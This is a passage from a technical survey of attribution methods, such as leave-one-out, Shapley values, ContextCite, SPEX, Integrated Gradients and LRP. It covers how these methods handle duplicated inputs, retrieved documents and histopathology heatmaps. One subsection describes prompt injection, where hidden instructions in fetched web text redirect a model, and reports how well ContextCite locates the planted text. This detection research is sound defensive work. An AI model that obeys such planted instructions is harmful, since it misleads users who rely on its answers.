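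| Rule | Leave-one-out (A, B, C) | Shapley value (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1, 1, −1 | 1, 1, −1 |
| Maximum | 0, 0, 0 | 1.5, 1.5, 0 |
| Median | 3, 3, 0 | 1.5, 1.5, 0 |

A's and B's scores are *redundant* under the maximum, since either can replace the other, but they *interact* under the median, where neither 8 has any effect without the other. Someone who suspects assessor A and sees "1.5, 1.5, 0" can't tell whether removing A's score would leave the output at 8 or lower it to 5. Leave-one-out measures this directly. But under the maximum it gives both A and C a zero, even though A's score is enough to produce the output and C's is irrelevant.

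If an input's Shapley value is higher than its leave-one-out value, this indicates that the input is redundant with others, and a lower Shapley value indicates that it interacts with them. With many inputs this comparison is only a rough guide, because an input can be redundant with one input and interact with another, and the two effects can cancel.

A positive Shapley value doesn't show that an input is needed. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (You, 2026) makes this point about combinations of models. If two models behave identically and either alone achieves a score of 1, each has a Shapley value of 1/2, although removing either one would leave the score at 1.

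Philosophers of causation have long studied this problem under the name *overdetermination*. In the usual sense, an overdetermining cause contributes to an effect without being necessary for it (*On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, 2017). In a standard example, used by Mueller (2024) in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at once and shatter it. Either rock alone would have shattered the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause.

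Mueller recommends adding causes as well as removing them. On the panel, adding them is the sufficiency test again, which A's 8 alone passes under the maximum and fails under the median. Adding inputs one at a time detects redundant causes but misses those that work only together, while removing them one at a time does the reverse. Mueller was writing about components inside neural networks, and noted that nobody had yet shown this exact kind of redundancy among the components of a large language model. Several components usually add to an effect, so removing one still changes it measurably. By contrast, the documents and reports that people feed to aggregators often repeat one another.

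### Three questions about a repeated fact

In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied facts that appear more than once in long PDF documents. One of their questions is what share of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The benchmark's answer key lists a chart on page 7 as the source of the answer, 92%, but the figure also appears in that page's text and in a chart and a sentence on page 34.

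Yuan and colleagues separate three things a tester might want to know:

- *Necessity*: does the answer change when one particular passage or chart is gone?
- *Dependence on the fact*: does the answer change when every statement of the fact is gone?
- *Source*: which statement did the model use?

They first measured how common copies are, using 420 questions from two benchmarks. In MMLongBench-Doc, 19.5% of the test questions had an exact copy of a required fact outside the location in the answer key. In MMDocRAG, where the model receives 15 retrieved passages and images, 28% of the questions had a passage or image outside the key that supplied a required fact by itself. Over half of the questions about financial reports had copies, compared with 4% of those about tutorial slides. A language model annotated the questions, and two people who independently checked 60 of them found that it had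 mostly erred by missing copies. Correcting for this raises both rates to roughly a third, although the correction is based on very few questions.

The next experiment measured how copies affect a removal test. Yuan and colleagues chose 157 facts, 59 with copies and 98 as controls. For nearly every fact, the model answered a question from six pages, which included the copy if there was one. The researchers first covered the location given in the answer key with grey boxes, then covered every statement of the fact they knew of. For the facts with copies, the table shows what happened to answers that were correct before any masking.

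| Model | Correct answers | Still correct, key location masked | Still correct, all known statements masked | Survived the first mask but not the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% | 55% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% | 46% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% | 41% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76% | 20% | 56% |

Testing only the key location would therefore make it appear unnecessary for 41–56% of the correct answers, even though those answers depended on the fact stated there. Covering an equal area of random text changed only 4–10% of answers, so the grey boxes themselves were not the main cause of the changed answers.

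The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 25 to 32 answers per model and the researchers chose the facts instead of drawing them at random. Two models also failed a check set in advance, because too many control answers survived the masking. In most of those cases, the researchers had missed a place where the fact was still visible. Such misses would make the effect look smaller, so the general finding seems safe.

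This mistake can cause a safeguard to withhold correct answers. EVICT, a published safeguard, masks the region that a model cites and withholds the answer if it stays the same. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B always cited the location in the answer key, EVICT would withhold 86% of its correct answers about facts with copies. Benchmarks can also hide the problem. DocAttriBench has an answer key built by masking, and it excludes ambiguous cases. It contains 68% of the eligible questions without copies that Yuan and colleagues had annotated, but only 37% of those with copies, so it tests removal methods on fewer of the cases in which removal misleads.

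Masking can't establish which input the answer came from. Suppose the model took the 92% from the chart and did not use the sentence. When the chart is masked, the model can get the figure from the sentence, so the answer survives. Masking the sentence changes nothing, and masking both removes the answer. All three results would be the same if the model had used the sentence and ignored the chart. The same ambiguity arises with the panel. One program could find the maximum by going through the scores from A to C and keeping the first 8 it reaches, and another could go from C to A. They give the same answer on every possible panel, but the first takes its 8 from A and the second from B.

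Philosophers call it *preemption* when one cause produces an effect that another would otherwise have produced. For example, Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's rock would have broken a moment later. This happens inside models too. Mueller cites research on language models in which disabling one component causes a backup to take over.

When two inputs contain the same figure, a tester could change it in one of them, rather than remove an input, and see which figure the model returns. But the inputs would then contradict each other, and the model may process them differently from two that agree. For a supervisor worried about bias, it is usually more useful to know whether the answer depends on a claim than which copy of the claim the model used, because the supervisor can then check the claim itself.

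### Duplicate features in a malware detector

Unlike leave-one-out, which overlooks copies of a feature, the Shapley value divides the credit among them. Mohseni and colleagues prove this for a model that uses a single feature, which is one of $m$ in the data with exactly the same information. As before, missing inputs are filled in only with values that fit the inputs present. In each order of adding the features, the first of the $m$ reveals what the others contain, so it gets all the credit. Each comes first in $1/m$ of the orders, so each gets $1/m$ of the credit, including those the model never uses.

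They tested this on EMBER-2018, a dataset of features extracted from Windows programs. They used SHAP, a family of methods for calculating or estimating Shapley values, to explain malware detectors, and then added an exact copy of each of 20 features. The originals' total SHAP credit fell from 4.08 to 2.06, a 49.5% loss, compared with the 50% the formula predicts. The copies received 2.26, and the detector's accuracy stayed the same.

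That detector was a set of decision trees built with LightGBM. In a longer series with up to 100 added copies, the original features lost an average of 44.6% of their credit. With XGBoost, another tree-building program, they lost 37.9% on average, but the results varied widely, with some groups of features losing more than 80% and others gaining credit.

Mohseni and colleagues interpret this as instability in the explanation alone, because they say they held the detectors fixed. But they explain the results by how the two programs choose among identical features when building trees, which suggests that they rebuilt the detectors with the copies included. If so, the new detectors may have used the copies, and an explanation that divides the credit would be faithful to them. This doubt doesn't affect the proof, but it makes the experiment weaker evidence that a correct explanation can shift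 when the model hasn't changed.

In either case, a ranked list splits an important signal into several entries that each look minor. Yuan and colleagues found the same split in documents when they used ContextCite, which estimates influence by fitting a regression to random removals. When a fact had a copy, the passage in the answer key scored about a third as high as such passages did for facts without a copy. All the statements of a copied fact together scored about as high as a single uncopied one. A biased claim repeated across ten websites could therefore determine an answer even though no single website looked important.

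### Remedies and what they give up

The obvious remedy is to remove all the copies together, which requires finding them first. Yuan and colleagues automated the search. A vision-language model writes down the fact in the passage under test, a text search finds other places that might state it, and the model checks each one. Masking every place it accepted lowered the share of surviving answers from 76–86% to 32–38% in three models. Masking the annotated copies lowered the share to 20–24%, so the automatic method achieved 78% of the reduction that masking the annotated copies did.

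The search still missed about half the pages with copies and fell short of the target set in advance. A cruder method, which masks every block of text containing the key number or phrase, removed the answers at least as thoroughly but covered three times the area. The same number often means something else elsewhere in a report, so the cruder method also deletes unrelated material.

Group removal also loses detail. Removing A and B together lowers both the maximum and the median by 3, so the single removals are also needed to show whether one 8 would have been enough. Trying every possible group is infeasible for more than a few inputs. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds a group one item at a time.

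*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) adds the inputs in every possible order, as the Shapley value does, but scores each input by its minimum contribution instead of its average. An input gets a positive score only if it adds something in every order. In their example, $X_1$ influences $X_2$, $X_2$ influences $X_3$, and $X_3$ influences the outcome. The Shapley values are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6, which suggests that all three variables are worth measuring. The minimums are 0, 0 and 1. Once $X_3$ is known, the other two add no information about the outcome, so a statistician can drop them.

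This helps in choosing variables for a model, as Zheng and Raskutti intended. It is much less suited to dividing credit, because two exact copies both get zero. It also relies on *null monotonicity*, which requires that an input adding nothing to some set of inputs also add nothing to any larger set. The median violates this condition. A's 8 adds nothing when it arrives first but adds 3 when B's 8 is already there, so A's minimum is 0 even though the output depends on A. Zheng and Raskutti prove that when the condition holds, the minimum is zero exactly when the leave-one-out value is zero. For an aggregator that anyone can rerun, MinShap then finds the same unnecessary inputs as leave-one-out but takes more work. Its advantage is in statistical problems, where each variable's effect has to be estimated from noisy data.

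Interaction indices take a different approach and give a number to each pair of inputs. For A and B, with a set $S$ of other inputs already present, the basic quantity is

$$v(S\cup\{A,B\})-v(S\cup\{A\})-v(S\cup\{B\})+v(S).$$

The index for A and B is −3 for the maximum, +3 for the median and 0 for the mean, with or without C, so it separates the two cases that the Shapley value does not distinguish. However, the explanation is longer and harder to read, since ten documents form 45 pairs and 300 image patches form 44,850. Pairs can also understate redundancy among larger groups. If C had also given an 8, the index for A and B under the maximum would still be −3 without C's score, but 0 with it, because C's score alone would already raise the output to 8.

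A related measure from information theory is how much information two inputs provide together beyond what they provide separately. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) applies it, alongside Shapley values, to the search methods that fetch documents for a language model. Mohseni and colleagues apply it to groups of malware features and find that some, such as a program's header and its list of imported functions, are informative mainly in combination. A positive number means redundancy in the first paper but extra information from the combination in the second, so readers have to check which convention a paper uses. Both papers compute averages over a dataset, so neither result explains an individual output.

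When the inputs are other models, You proposes measuring how far each model's behaviour departs from the best weighted mixture of the rest. In You's tests, an exact clone scored close to zero. In a simulated example, a specialist model had a low Shapley value but was the hardest to replace. The measure requires running all the models on the same inputs. It describes how unusual a model is, not how much it influenced the aggregator.

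### Valuing documents in a written answer

The formulas above require a numerical output, but a chatbot's answer is text. One solution, used in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), is to explain each fragment of the generated text separately. According to the paper, this is feasible only for a few documents, and treating them as independent is unrealistic because documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap.

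Another solution is to have a language model grade the answer and then divide the grade among the inputs. Ye and Yoganarasimhan do this to work out what a platform should pay the people whose documents it summarises. They asked two questions about each of 24 Amazon products and generated summaries from the eight most relevant reviews. Computing exact Shapley values takes 255 summaries per question, one for each non-empty selection of reviews. Simpler payment rules differed from the Shapley values by more than 150% on average when the money was split equally, and by more than 30% when it was weighted by relevance. A relevance score rates each review on its own, so a duplicate review earns as much as the original.

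Cluster Shapley reduces the work by grouping reviews with similar content, calculating a Shapley value for each group, and splitting it equally among the members. In the reported tests, it needed far fewer summaries than standard approximations to reach the same accuracy. Grouping also helps a supervisor because it keeps the credit for a repeated claim within one group. However, the equal split assumes that every review in a group contributes equally, so a review that adds a false detail of its own gets the same credit as the others.

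Dividing a grade among the documents also changes what the attribution means. It describes how much each document contributed to the answer's quality, as judged by the grader, and a slanted answer can still be fluent, relevant and complete. Grades can also be erratic. Patel and colleagues report that their grading model gave average scores of 0.3 and 1.0 to two answers that human readers would consider equivalent.

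Their own method, MaxShapley, avoids repeated grading by examining only the finished answer. A language model splits the answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. The value of a set of sources $S$ is then

$$U(S)=\sum_j w_j\max_{i\in S} s_{ij},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is source $i$'s support for point $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight of that point. Because each point counts only its best source, the Shapley values need no further calls to a model. Suppose three sources support a point with scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. All three share the first 0.2 equally, the two stronger sources share the next 0.4, and the strongest gets the last 0.4 alone. The results are about 0.07, 0.27 and 0.67, which add up to 1.

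Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on about 100 questions from each of three datasets, with six sources per question. On one dataset, MuSiQue, the overlap between the top-ranked sources and those people had marked as relevant was 0.88, where 1 is perfect. MaxShapley processed 5.4% as much text as computing exact Shapley values required. Its rankings agreed strongly with the exact ones on two datasets and moderately on the third.

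MaxShapley never runs the chatbot without a source, so it measures how well the sources support the answer, which may differ from how the chatbot produced it. If the chatbot already knew a fact from training, a document that states the fact gets full credit even if it had no effect on the answer. No source can get a negative score, and a document that caused the chatbot to leave something out gets no credit for the omission, because the key points come only from what the answer includes. Two sources that independently confirm a point share the credit, just as two copies of the same press release would. Patel and colleagues suggest that future work give extra value to corroboration, but such a method would first have to distinguish independent confirmation from repetition.

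## Surrogate models: explaining the aggregator through a simpler one

Exact Shapley values require running the aggregator on every subset of its inputs. This takes 8 runs for three assessors and 1,024 for ten documents, and is infeasible for the hundred or so sentences of a long article. A surrogate method instead runs the aggregator on a sample of subsets, fits a simple formula to the results, and uses the formula's weights as the attribution.

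The formula is usually a weighted sum. Let $z_i$ be 1 if input $i$ is present and 0 if the reference value replaces it. The surrogate is

$$g(z)=w_0+\sum_i w_i z_i,$$

and the fitting procedure chooses the weights that minimise

$$\sum_{z}\pi(z)\,\big[v(z)-g(z)\big]^2,$$

where $v(z)$ is the aggregator's output for that subset and $\pi(z)$ sets how much the subset counts. The weight $w_i$ is the effect of adding input $i$. The formula assumes that this effect is the same whichever other inputs are present.

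### Fitting a line to the panel

Three assessors give only eight subsets, few enough to use them all. The surrogate for the mean is exact. It starts at 5, adds 1 each for A and B, and subtracts 1 for C. When all subsets count equally, the best weights for both the maximum and the median are 1.5 for A, 1.5 for B and 0 for C. These two surrogates differ only in their starting value $w_0$, called the intercept, which is 5.75 for the maximum and 4.25 for the median.

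| Scores present (with or without C) | Maximum | Its surrogate | Median | Its surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 5 | 5.75 | 5 | 4.25 |
| One of A and B | 8 | 7.25 | 5 | 5.75 |
| Both A and B | 8 | 8.75 | 8 | 7.25 |

Each surrogate is wrong by 0.75 on every subset, including the full panel it is supposed to explain. The usual measure of fit, $R^2$, is the share of the variation in the output that the surrogate accounts for. It is 2/3 for both rules, which correctly indicates that the explanation misses a third of the variation. But the weights and $R^2$ are the same for both rules, so, like the Shapley values, they don't show whether A and B are redundant or interact.

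### How LIME and KernelSHAP weight the subsets

The best-known surrogate methods differ mainly in $\pi(z)$. One is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), from 2016. According to *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), LIME gives a subset more weight the closer it is to the original input, and the user picks by rule of thumb how fast the weight falls with distance.

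The surrogate's values for the panel depend on how steeply the weight falls. If it falls so steeply that only the full panel and the single removals matter, the surrogate reproduces the leave-one-out values, which are 0, 0, 0 for the maximum and 3, 3, 0 for the median. If the weight doesn't fall at all, the surrogate gives 1.5, 1.5, 0 for both rules.

KernelSHAP, from 2017, runs the same kind of regression with a fixed weighting that makes the fitted weights equal the Shapley values once every subset is included. A subset with $s$ of the $n$ inputs counts

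$$\pi(s)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}.$$

This weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the surrogate must match the aggregator exactly on both. Among the other subsets, the weight is largest for those that are nearly empty or nearly full. With ten documents, a subset of one or nine counts 70 times as much as a subset of five.

For the panel, KernelSHAP's surrogate starts at 5 and adds 1.5 each for A and B, which gives the correct 8 when all the scores are present. The formula, including the intercept, is the same for the maximum and the median. Being exact when no scores or all scores are present makes the surrogate less accurate for the other subsets, and it is off by 1.5 whenever exactly one of A and B is present. Its $R^2$ over all eight subsets is only 1/3.

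### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang and colleagues adapted the approach to language models that answer from a supplied text. Their method, ContextCite, usually treats each sentence of the text as one input, which they call a source. It has four steps:

1. Keep or delete each source at random, with equal probability, and repeat this to get a set of shortened texts, called ablations.
2. For each ablation, compute the probability $f$ that the model would have written its original response. The model doesn't write a new one.
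3. Convert each probability to $\log\frac{f}{1-f}$, the same formula that turned a voter's accuracy into a voting weight. Probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, which suits a straight line badly, and the converted values have no such limits.
4. Fit a weighted sum with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and so sets many of them to exactly zero. The remaining weights are the attributions.

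ContextCite weights all ablations equally, so it is roughly LIME with a constant weighting. The penalty in the last step keeps the number of runs manageable. An ordinary regression needs at least as many runs as there are sources, but with the penalty, if only $k$ of the $d$ sources matter, the number needed grows in proportion to $k\log d$. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, 32 ablations were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the response, and the effect of deleting both was about the sum of the effects of deleting each alone.

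Two measures test the result. The *top-k log-probability drop* deletes the $k$ sources with the highest scores and records how much less likely the original response $R$ becomes:

$$\log p(R\mid \text{full text})-\log p(R\mid \text{text without the top } k).$$

It is close to comprehensiveness, on a logarithmic scale. The *linear datamodeling score* tests the whole list of scores. The tester draws new random ablations, predicts the effect of each by adding up the scores of the sources it keeps, and computes the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities. A value of 1 means the predictions rank all the ablations in the right order.

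If we treat the panel's output as the log-probability, the linear datamodeling score is 0.82 for both the maximum and the median, so it doesn't distinguish them, and neither does $R^2$. The top-k drop does, because deleting A alone lowers only the median, while deleting A and B lowers both outputs. Reporting the drop for several values of $k$ is therefore an easy way to check for redundancy among the top-ranked inputs.

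Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and textual similarity. They used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, which covered questions about a single article, questions that need several documents, and news summaries. With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives on both small models tested, and more ablations could improve it. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. No method can beat leave-one-out on top-1 drop, because leave-one-out measures that drop directly. ContextCite also found more influential sources than KernelSHAP, especially when ablations were few.

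The method's linear datamodeling scores were lower when the inputs were single words, perhaps because a statement depends on many words at once and words depend on one another more than sentences do. This should matter less to supervisors, who mostly want to compare whole documents or reports.

### Finding a poisoned passage

Text fetched from the web can contain a hidden instruction to the model, an attack called prompt injection. If the attack works, the sentence containing the instruction should get a high score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on three sets of attacks. It ranked the planted text first in 90% of 20 handwritten cases, 85% of 22 cases optimised by an algorithm, and 99% of 91 cases in a third set, which was also optimised. Their summary figure of "more than 95%" fits the largest set but not the two smaller ones.

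In one failure, the planted instruction only made the model add a wrong reference to "10-ball" to an otherwise normal answer about a pool player, and other sentences scored higher. In another, the model refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. The model also refused without the planted text, so the attribution was probably right.

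These conditions favour a surrogate, because each attack was confined to one place and most changed the response drastically. By contrast, a slanted source tends to shift an answer slightly, as in the "10-ball" case, and its claims may appear in several documents.

### Few sources, or many copies

The case for linear surrogates rests on the observation that most statements by a language model have only a handful of relevant sources, even in long texts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found this by deleting sources one at a time and counting a source as relevant if its deletion changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more. When few sources matter and each contributes something different, a weighted sum is a good description, and LASSO can find it with few runs.

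But the count of sources that matter relies on leave-one-out, which can miss a source when another contains the same information. The evidence that few sources matter is therefore weakest where a linear surrogate is likely to fail. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect problems when many sources contain the same information, and they suggest checking the surrogate's fit on a few held-out ablations.

That check can fail too. Suppose ten assessors all give 8 and the rule is the maximum. Of the 1,024 subsets, only the empty one gives a different output. A linear model fitted to all of them gives each assessor a weight of 0.006 and has an $R^2$ of about 0.01, which would be a clear warning. But with 32 random ablations, there is only a 3% chance that any of them removes all ten scores. Otherwise, the output is always 8, so the regression gives every assessor a weight of zero and predicts every held-back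 ablation perfectly, while $R^2$ and the rank correlation are undefined because the output doesn't vary.

If the inputs were documents, such a result would naturally suggest that the model answered from memory. ContextCite gives low scores to a document whose facts the model had already learned in training, and *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adapts attribution scores to label which parts of a text the model relied on and which it had already learned. Running the model once more without any documents would help. If the answer stays the same, memory is a plausible explanation, and if it changes, the documents mattered and probably repeat one another. KernelSHAP includes this run by design, and each of the ten assessors would get a Shapley value of 0.3.

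*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) proposes to deal with repetition by giving each input credit only for information that the rest of the context does not supply. In its example, two people give a visitor the same directions to a café, and the first person should get the credit. But the paper's theory gives exact duplicates zero credit each, so neither person gets any. The proposal therefore misses the influence of a repeated claim, as leave-one-out does.

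### Adding interactions to the surrogate

A richer formula can remove the ambiguity. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 when A's and B's scores are present. With one extra term for the pair, the surrogates become exact:

$$\text{maximum}=5+3a+3b-3ab,\qquad \text{median}=5+3ab.$$

The last coefficient is the interaction index for A and B, which is negative for redundancy and positive for a joint effect. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for such interactions in language models with up to about a thousand inputs. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", a linear explanation gives "never" and "fails" separate positive scores, although only the two words together make the review positive. When a model described a picture as a dog playing with a basketball, SPEX found a positive interaction between the dog and the ball and negative interactions between different parts of the dog,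 each of which was partly enough to recognise the dog.

Testing every combination of inputs is infeasible, so SPEX relies on the fact that only a few combinations matter much. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) adds that when a large group of inputs interacts, smaller groups within it usually do too. It first fits a collection of decision trees, which are good at finding such nested patterns, and then extracts the important interactions from the trees.

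Both papers define faithfulness as $R^2$ on new random removals. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX scored roughly 15% to 25% higher than a linear fit. The linear fit stopped improving as the number of runs grew, so its remaining error came from the linear formula, not too little data. But for a text of 100 sentences, the sample sizes in the ProxySPEX experiments correspond to between 1,300 and 5,300 runs, compared with 32 for ContextCite.

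Butler and colleagues also report that SHAP values can have an $R^2$ below zero on this test, which is worse than predicting the average output every time. This can happen with just three assessors who all give 8. If the aggregator takes the maximum, each assessor has a Shapley value of 1, so the surrogate predicts 6 when one score is present and 7 when two are. The true output is 8 both times, and $R^2$ is about −0.9. The Shapley values still divide the 3 points correctly, but they aren't meant to predict the output when half the inputs are removed, and a low $R^2$ is a reason not to use them for that.

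### Cheaper methods and conflicting rankings

With 32 runs, a ContextCite explanation takes about 32 times as much compute as the response. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) reduces the number of runs by training a surrogate that takes the model's attention weights as input. The trained surrogate can then explain new examples with little compute.

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) speeds up leave-one-out by reusing computations that the shortened texts have in common, testing whole paragraphs first and examining only the promising ones sentence by sentence, and using a small language model in place of the large one. Leave-one-out scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model that wrote the answers, and a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. Together, these shortcuts can make the calculation more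 than 300 times faster.

Liu and colleagues report that AttriBoT matches ContextCite's faithfulness with far less compute. They measure faithfulness as agreement with the large model's own leave-one-out scores, which ContextCite isn't designed to estimate, since its ablations delete about half the text. The comparison shows that AttriBoT is the better choice for someone who wants leave-one-out scores. It doesn't show which method is better when the text contains duplicates, because even exact leave-one-out scores are misleading in that case.

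None of these shortcuts comes with a guarantee. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) make this objection to surrogates and gradient methods in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, and present an algorithm with a proven guarantee. It estimates all the leave-one-out values to a chosen precision, and the number of model evaluations depends on that precision but not on the length of the text. The proof assumes that the output changes smoothly as inputs gradually fade out, and the method needs access to the model's internals. They tested it on a model with 1 billion parameters.

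*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* reports a less favorable result for ContextCite, using 200 questions with five passages each. Its test masks parts of the input from most to least important, then in the opposite order, and measures the area between the two resulting curves. Random scores get 0, and exact Shapley values got 0.72. LIME and several versions of KernelSHAP got between 0.65 and 0.72, depending on the number of runs. ContextCite got 0.38, and MIRAGE, which uses gradients to trace context-sensitive words back to documents, got 0.25.

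The study attributes the gap to how finely each method scored the answer. LIME and KernelSHAP scored each word fragment separately, whereas ContextCite and MIRAGE, as used in the study, scored the answer as a whole. To compare them, the researchers assumed that each document had the same influence on every fragment, which is wrong whenever different parts of an answer come from different documents. The result is not evidence against linear surrogates, because LIME is also one and did as well as the exact Shapley values. ContextCite can also score any chosen sentence or phrase, and after its first 32 runs, each further statement takes little extra computation. A supervisor who suspects one claim in a long answer should ask for the attribution of that claim, since a single score for the whole answer could obscure which document the claim came from.

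## Reading influence from attention weights, gradients and relevance scores

Running an aggregator dozens of times per output is practical for a page of text, but a microscope slide of tissue divides into thousands of patches. The slides in *xMIL* (Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, 2024) averaged about 10,500 patches, so removing each patch once would take thousands of runs per slide. It takes much less computation to use numbers the model has already computed, such as attention weights, or numbers from a backward pass through the network. Developers colour each patch by its number and lay the result over the slide as a heatmap.

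### Why attention weights look like an explanation

Attention-weighted pooling averages the features $h_k$ of a slide's patches, using positive weights $a_k$ that sum to one. The weights are computed from the patches' raw scores, $s_k=w^{\top}\tanh(Vh_k)$, where $w$ and $V$ are learned in training. Ilse and colleagues assumed that a slide is malignant exactly when at least one of its patches is, so a good model should put high weights on the malignant patches. They called the weights only a proxy for classifying each patch.

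Later papers are often less careful. *Breast Cancer Recurrence Risk Prediction Based on Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) says attention scores "represent the diagnostic importance of each region". *Initialization matters in few-shot adaptation of vision-language models for histopathological image classification* (2026) uses attention scores to identify the patches most relevant to the diagnosis.

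### A weight is not a contribution

Suppose an aggregator gives three inputs these weights, and the reference value is 5:

| Input | Weight | Weight × input | Contribution compared with 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

The output is 5, the same as if all three inputs were 5. The first input has the largest weight but adds nothing, because it equals the reference value. The other two inputs have equal weights but push the output in opposite directions, and because the weights are positive, they don't indicate direction. If the weights stayed fixed, raising the first input by one point would raise the output by 0.8, so the weight does measure sensitivity.

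In a real model, the weights change when an input is removed. If the inputs are 5, 8 and 8 with the same weights, the output is 5.6. Deleting the first input leaves the other two with a weight of 0.5 each, and the output rises to 8. The first input therefore lowered the output by 2.4 by taking weight from the others, even though its contribution relative to a baseline of 5 is still zero. So the weight alone doesn't show whether a heavily weighted input matters a great deal or not at all.

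The classifier after the pooling step makes the attention weights even harder to interpret. Sun, Tessier and colleagues (2025) note in *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* that patches with low attention can still contribute substantially because the network is nonlinear.

The weights also sum to one when none of the inputs is relevant. *DTFD-MIL* (2022) reports that attention heatmaps always showed strong false positive regions on tumour-free slides. Those heatmaps use weights rescaled so that the highest on each slide is 1 and the lowest is 0, which gives some patch the brightest colour however small the differences between weights are.

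### The dispute over attention

In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that the attention weights of text classifiers often agreed poorly with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could produce nearly the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the model's own weights could still be an accurate explanation even if other weights produced the same output. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had constructed the alternative weights for individual outputs without training a model that would produce them.

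Researchers now mostly test whether attention weights reflect influence separately for each kind of model. For language models the results are mixed, including in the ContextCite experiments. In pathology the evidence is mostly against raw attention. *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* tested models by modifying patches in slides and found that attention maps often highlight regions that don't directly influence the prediction.

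### Integrated Gradients

A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes in an input, so it can be misleading about large ones. When a model is almost certain, its probability barely responds to a small change in any patch, and every gradient is close to zero. Integrated Gradients deals with this by collecting gradients all the way from the reference values to the actual inputs:

1. Set every input to its reference value.
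2. Move all the inputs towards their actual values together, in small equal steps, and record each input's gradient at every step.
3. Average each input's gradients and multiply by the distance that input moved.

In symbols, with inputs $x$ and reference values $x'$,

$$\phi_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)\,dt.$$

The method's attributions add up to the change in output, $f(x)-f(x')$. When the output is the mean of the panel's scores, every gradient is always 1/3, so the assessors' attributions are 1, 1 and −1, the same as their Shapley values.

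Under the maximum, the largest input has a gradient of 1 and all the others have 0. Assessors A and B are tied at every step, so depending on the software, A may get all 3 points, B may get them, or they may split them. All of these add up correctly. Lowering B's score from 8 to 7 breaks the tie:

| Rule | Output for 8, 7, 2 | Integrated Gradients (A, B, C) | Shapley value (A, B, C) | Leave-one-out (A, B, C) |
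|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 8 | 3, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Median | 7 | 0, 2, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 2, 2, 0 |

Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to whichever score the rule returns. When the rule is the median, A gets no credit, even though removing its score would lower the output from 7 to 5. A guarantee that attributions add up to the total is therefore weak. Integrated Gradients is also subject to an impossibility theorem about what attributions can reveal.

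The same pattern makes maximum pooling hard to train, because only the patch with the highest value receives a learning signal. Ilse and colleagues cited this problem when they proposed a weighted average instead. *Interpretable and Interactive Deep Multiple Instance Learning for Dental Caries Classification* (Bergner, Rohrer and colleagues, 2021) found that its model could not fit its training data when attention was replaced with a maximum. Some models take the maximum of each feature separately, so several patches can have gradients, each for the features where it has the highest value.

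### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the model's output score and passes it backwards through the network. Each unit divides the relevance it receives among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. At the end, the method adds up the relevance of each patch's features. For a single feature with values $x_k$, the rule that Hense and colleagues use at the attention step is

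$$R_k=\frac{a_kx_k}{\sum_j a_jx_j}\,R,$$

where $R$ is the relevance that reaches the pooled value.

LRP's relevance scores add up to the model's output, while Integrated Gradients' scores add up to the difference between that output and the output at a chosen reference. For the inputs 5, 8 and 2 above, LRP gives 4, 0.8 and 0.2, which add up to the output, 5. With the weights fixed, Integrated Gradients gives 0, +0.3 and −0.3. The two methods disagree about the first input because LRP in effect compares it with zero rather than with the chosen reference.

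The sign of a relevance score is hard to interpret when a model output of zero has no particular meaning. In *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) worked with a score for faulty DNA repair in breast tumours, for which doctors use a cutoff of 42. They trained a model to predict the score's difference from 42, so that positive relevance counts as evidence for a score above the cutoff. A hospital that had already deployed a model predicting the raw score would have to retrain it to use this approach, and the heatmap would then describe the retrained model, not the original.

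The rule also treats the attention weights as constants. For the inputs 5, 8 and 8, it gives the first input a relevance of +4, although deleting that input raises the output. Integrated Gradients can capture some of this dilution if it also accounts for how the weights change with the inputs.

### Testing heatmaps on tissue slides

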